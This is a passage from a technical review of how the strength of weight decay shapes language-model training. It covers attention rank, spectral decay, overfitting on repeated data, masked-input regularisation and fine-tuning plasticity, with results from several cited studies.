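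They then set the decay of the attention and feedforward weights separately. The table gives part of their grid. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Feedforward λ | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

The best combination was a weight decay of 0.1 for attention and 0.25 for the feedforward weights, but its perplexity was only 0.06 lower than with a uniform 0.25. At all five feedforward strengths in the full grid, perplexity was slightly higher with an attention decay of 0.25 than with 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign that reducing rank too much does harm. But stronger decay can also change how fast the attention layers learn, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

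They also examined the released Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and found that corresponding rows of its query and key matrices had nearly equal norms. The L2 penalty equals the nuclear norm when these norms are equal, so the penalty favoured low rank in this large production model. However, the nearly equal norms do not show that the penalty was strong enough to remove any directions.

### Near-full rank at the default strength

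Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurements in a larger study of Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the rank of both products fell steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1, but both were still close to full rank at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1, the rank of the query–key product had roughly halved, while the value–projection product was still close to full rank.

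Each head in this model has 128 dimensions, so its products can use at most 128 of 2,048 directions. At the default λ, the rank is already near this ceiling, so removing weight decay could hardly raise it. Regularisation therefore does not limit the rank in ordinary pretraining. At λ = 1, weaker decay does raise the rank of the query–key product, which is one requirement for a regularisation limit. The other is that the rank stays the same with more parameters. Showing this would take wider heads, which Han and colleagues did not test separately.

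The default weight decay may have too little time to take effect. The OLMo-2 run lasted about 14,300 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.0004. On this schedule, a weight with no gradient would shrink by about 27% at λ = 0.1 and about 96% at λ = 1. The gradient-flow formula from the theory section suggests that, at λ = 0.1, about half of the initial imbalance between two multiplied matrices would remain at the end of the run, so the L2 penalty would not yet behave fully like a nuclear norm. Longer training may make little difference, since Han and colleagues also report nearly full rank in the fully trained OLMo-2 model of this size.

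Very strong decay has a more abrupt effect. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–projection product stayed about the same up to λ = 1, but at higher values both rank and performance collapsed. This matches the collapse under excessive decay reported in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*.

The spacing of the singular values could explain why one product loses rank gradually and the other suddenly. A nuclear-norm penalty subtracts the same amount, λ, from every singular value until it reaches zero. If the data support four directions with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the directions disappear one at a time as λ rises from 0.5 to 4. If the strengths are 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, all four remain until λ reaches 2, and all are gone by 2.3. This explanation is a conjecture for the two attention products, but the example shows that a rank that holds steady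 over a wide range of λ can still fall sharply under slightly stronger decay.

Han and colleagues also disagree with the earlier study about whether lower rank is harmful. In their OLMo-2 models, lower rank accompanied better performance up to λ = 0.6.

### Penalising rank directly

Near-full rank does not mean that a model needs all its directions. *Spectral Weight Decay* tests this with a decay rule that penalises the nuclear norm of each weight matrix. Let Z be the matrix after an ordinary optimiser step without decay, and let U and V hold its singular directions. The rule is

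W ← Z − αλUVᵀ

Spectral decay subtracts αλ from every singular value, whereas ordinary decay multiplies them all by nearly the same factor. If αλ = 0.001 and the singular values are 1 and 0.01, ordinary decay removes 0.1% of each, while spectral decay removes 0.1% of the larger and 10% of the smaller.

Spectral decay can more than halve a language model's effective rank with little loss of performance, and the lower rank makes the model easier to compress. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank r can be split into two factors with 2,000r numbers between them, which saves space only if r is below 500. When validation loss was allowed to rise by 4%, models with 500 million parameters could be compressed by a factor of 1.89 if trained with spectral decay, but only 1.14 if trained with standard decay.

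Most of the directions that a standard model uses are therefore not essential to its performance. Training keeps them because ordinary decay puts little extra pressure on the weakest ones. They are harder to remove later. When the researchers applied spectral decay only in a short fine-tuning run after the main training, they needed a much larger λ and lost more performance at the same rank.

Spectral decay also reduced memorisation of wrong labels in small networks that classified handwritten digits, which is direct evidence of lower effective capacity at a fixed parameter count. With 60% of the training labels replaced at random, it raised their accuracy on clean test data by up to 17.8 percentage points over ordinary decay. For BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, it improved text classification by up to 4.6 points over an L2 penalty. Both methods penalised the change from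 BERT's pretrained weights, so they limited what fine-tuning could add. The comparison assumes a fixed training length with no early stopping, which gives the networks time to memorise.

### Larger models that look worse

Language models usually train on each text about once, but high-quality text is becoming scarce relative to computing power. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how best to train on a fixed 200 million tokens. They first kept λ at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher validation loss than the one with 600 million.

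They then tuned λ as well. The last column gives the decay per step at the peak learning rate.

| Parameters | Best λ | Learning rate | Epochs | Decay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.32% |

With these settings, loss fell with every increase in size. The 300-million-parameter model reached 3.57, compared with 3.75 for the best model of any size at the default λ. Extra parameters appear useless or harmful on this much data at λ = 0.1 because the regularisation is too weak. Tuning λ at only one size is not enough. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best value of 0.8 at every size, loss no longer fell consistently as the models grew.

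The best λ is four times as high for the largest model as for the smallest, but the decay per step is only a third higher because the best learning rate is lower. Each optimum is approximate, since the search only tried values of λ that differed by factors of two. The difference between tuned and default decay is much larger. For the 300-million-parameter model, peak decay was 0.01% of each weight per step in the best run at the default λ of 0.1, compared with 0.48% in the tuned run. Strong decay also made a higher learning rate and more epochs worthwhile.

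The largest model probably did worse at the default weight decay because it overfit. When Kim and colleagues trained every size for four epochs, training loss fell as the models grew, but validation loss eventually rose. The larger models could evidently store more of the training text. The comparison does not vary size alone, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and the 600-million-parameter model has 24. Kim and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the larger model did better once they had tuned its weight decay.

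### What a 300-million-parameter model can represent

A model with 300 million parameters can reach a lower loss than the tuned 3.57. Kim and colleagues trained eight such models, used them to generate new text, and trained a ninth with the same architecture on nine parts generated text to one part real text. The ninth model reached a loss of 3.36, so its nominal capacity includes a solution that ordinary training on the real text did not find.

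The best λ for the ninth model was only 0.1. Its training data repeated the real text 16 times, as the tuned 300-million-parameter model's had, but most of the data came from a much larger generated collection. Strong decay helped when a model of this size trained only on a small set of real text, but the size alone does not require it.

The best weight decay also depends on whether a model is used alone or averaged with others. Averaging the outputs of three models with 300 million parameters gave a lower loss than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues predict for a single model of unlimited size. Large ensembles usually did best when each member was trained with about half the decay and twice the epochs that suited a single model. Each member then overfits more, but its errors differ from those of the others, so averaging cancels some of them. A single large model could have enough capacity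 for everything the smaller ones learned, so parameter count alone does not explain its higher loss.

### A separate term for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how the cost of repetition depends on λ. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Let N be the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The simplest version of their formula for the validation loss is

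L = E + A/N^a + B/[U(1 + R)]^b + P·R·N/U

The first three terms are a standard scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The next two terms are the loss added by a small model and by too little training, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which grows with each extra pass over the data and with the number of parameters per unique token.

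The penalty coefficient P fell from 0.0231 at λ = 0.1 to 0.0071 at λ = 1, a drop of about 70%, and to 0.0008 at λ = 3. By contrast, switching to a more heavily filtered text collection changed P by about 5%.

Strong decay also has a cost. The following illustration puts the fitted values into the formula for a model with 250 million parameters that passes eight times over 100 million tokens:

| λ | Loss without overfitting | Overfitting penalty | Total |
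|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.27 | 0.40 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.27 | 0.23 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.12 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 3.71 | 0.01 | 3.73 |

(Totals may differ from the sums because of rounding.) The best of these strengths is λ = 1. At λ = 3 the model hardly overfits, but it predicts text badly for other reasons. Lovelace and colleagues found that the best λ rises when data are scarcer or more computing power is available.

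The estimated benefit of stronger weight decay depends on the formula. A version with four fitted coefficients matches the data better. For this model, it gives a penalty of about 0.24 at λ = 0.1 and 0.11 at λ = 1, a drop of 57% rather than 70%, although λ = 1 is still better overall. In this version, the penalty also grows faster than linearly with the number of extra passes.

New training runs supported the main prediction. With 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice under the formula was a model with 3 billion parameters trained for two epochs at λ = 0.1, or one with 1 billion parameters trained for six epochs at λ = 1. The smaller model reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the larger one.

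Lovelace and colleagues interpret the higher loss without overfitting as a sign that strong decay reduces effective capacity at a fixed parameter count. The estimate of E supports this, rising from 1.84 at λ = 0.1 to 2.05 at λ = 1. If the formula holds for larger models, this difference is a regularisation limit, which could be removed by weakening the decay but not by adding parameters. But E is an extrapolation to unlimited model size and data, and the learning rate was the same at every λ, so a poorly matched learning rate could account for some of the rise.

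Their single-epoch results also seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues. Lovelace and colleagues found that λ = 1 gave a higher loss than λ = 0.1 at every compute budget, while Han and colleagues, using 20 training tokens per parameter, got their lowest losses at λ between 0.5 and 1. Batch size may explain much of this difference. Lovelace and colleagues took a step every 65,536 tokens, and Han and colleagues took one about every million tokens when training their smallest model. After allowing for the learning rates, the same λ applied about 13 times as much decay per token in Lovelace and colleagues' runs. Their λ = 0.1 was therefore comparable to about 1.3 for Han and colleagues' smallest model, which is above the best value for that model.

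### Masking the input

Weight decay is not the only way to limit memorisation of repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined it with masked-input regularisation, which replaces a random share of the input tokens with a blank symbol. The model still has to predict each next token. Training minimises

loss on the original text + c × loss on the masked text

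where c sets the strength of the second term. The method resembles dropout applied to whole words. A model that has memorised a passage by its exact wording loses some of the cues it relies on, while a pattern that many passages share is easier to recover from the words that remain.

With 100 million unique tokens, strong weight decay alone lowered the validation loss of a model with 257 million parameters from 3.88 to 3.42. Adding masking to tuned decay gave a smaller improvement. At 1.4 billion parameters, masking lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and it helped with every random seed at every size. Xu and colleagues estimate that, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

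The average gain grew from 0.006 for the smallest, 72-million-parameter model to about 0.03 for the two largest. This is consistent with larger models having more spare capacity to memorise. The gains also show that strong decay had not removed all the harmful memorisation. Masking requires a second pass through the model for each batch, but the extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because a second pass over unmasked text would only have multiplied the loss by a constant.

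Xu and colleagues also tested strong decay on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. At λ = 0.1, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, lower than the 3.88 of an ordinary model of the same size. With strong decay in both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion model's apparent advantage came mostly from weak regularisation of the ordinary model.

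### Is weight decay an explicit regulariser after all?

These results seem to contradict the conclusion of D'Angelo and colleagues that weight decay is seldom or never useful as an explicit regulariser. Repetition of the training text explains much of the difference, since the language models of D'Angelo and colleagues made only about one pass over their text. In the formula of Lovelace and colleagues, the overfitting penalty is zero on the first pass, and Kim and colleagues found that the best λ falls as the amount of unique text grows.

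A model can still overfit in a single pass over its training data. Han and colleagues compared the loss of finished OLMo-2 models on text they had seen once in training with their loss on new text. The models predicted the training text better, and this gap shrank steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1. The usual training curve would not show this gap, because it plots the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it.

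How weight decay works also remains unclear when data is repeated. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers on the same data many times over, and decay still seemed to help through its effect on the learning rate and the noise in training. Strong decay could reduce overfitting on repeated text in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' runs, the loss with strong decay fell slowly at first and then quickly near the end, as the learning rate dropped, which suggests a large effect on optimisation.

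Neither Kim and colleagues nor Lovelace and colleagues trained a model without decay on repeated text at the same effective learning rate as a strongly decayed one. Their results therefore show that stronger decay lowers effective capacity for memorising repeated text, but not whether it does so directly or through optimisation.

### Worse pretraining, better fine-tuning

Han and colleagues found that a model that strong weight decay had made worse before fine-tuning was not always worse afterwards, which suggests that strong decay does more than reduce capacity. They fine-tuned their models on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They call a model's ability to learn from fine-tuning its plasticity.

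The clearest case is an OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Its validation loss rose with weight decay, from 2.609 at the default λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1. Before fine-tuning, the model with λ = 1 was also clearly worse on general benchmarks, with an average accuracy of 56% compared with 61% at the default. After fine-tuning on the six reasoning tasks, however, both models with stronger decay did noticeably better than the default model, and the model with λ = 0.3 did best.

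For the four models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of λ = 1 gave the best results after fine-tuning, although validation loss was lowest at 0.5 or 0.6 in three of them and at 1 in the largest. In one group of models, the advantage of strong decay persisted when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used for fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the advantage arises only because smaller weights change more at a given fine-tuning learning rate.

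Han and colleagues propose that strong decay leaves information in a form that is easier to use. Linear classifiers usually predicted a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the internal activations of strongly decayed models. Lower attention rank and less overfitting could also help adaptation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, because λ changes all of these properties at once. Models that adapted better sometimes forgot more of what they had learned in pretraining.

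Another possible explanation is that weight decay reduces effective capacity but not nominal capacity. It removes no parameters, so directions it suppressed in pretraining are still available for fine-tuning, whereas a smaller model would lack them. Fine-tuning a strongly decayed model and a smaller, weakly decayed one with the same validation loss, then comparing the results, would test whether the extra parameters matter.
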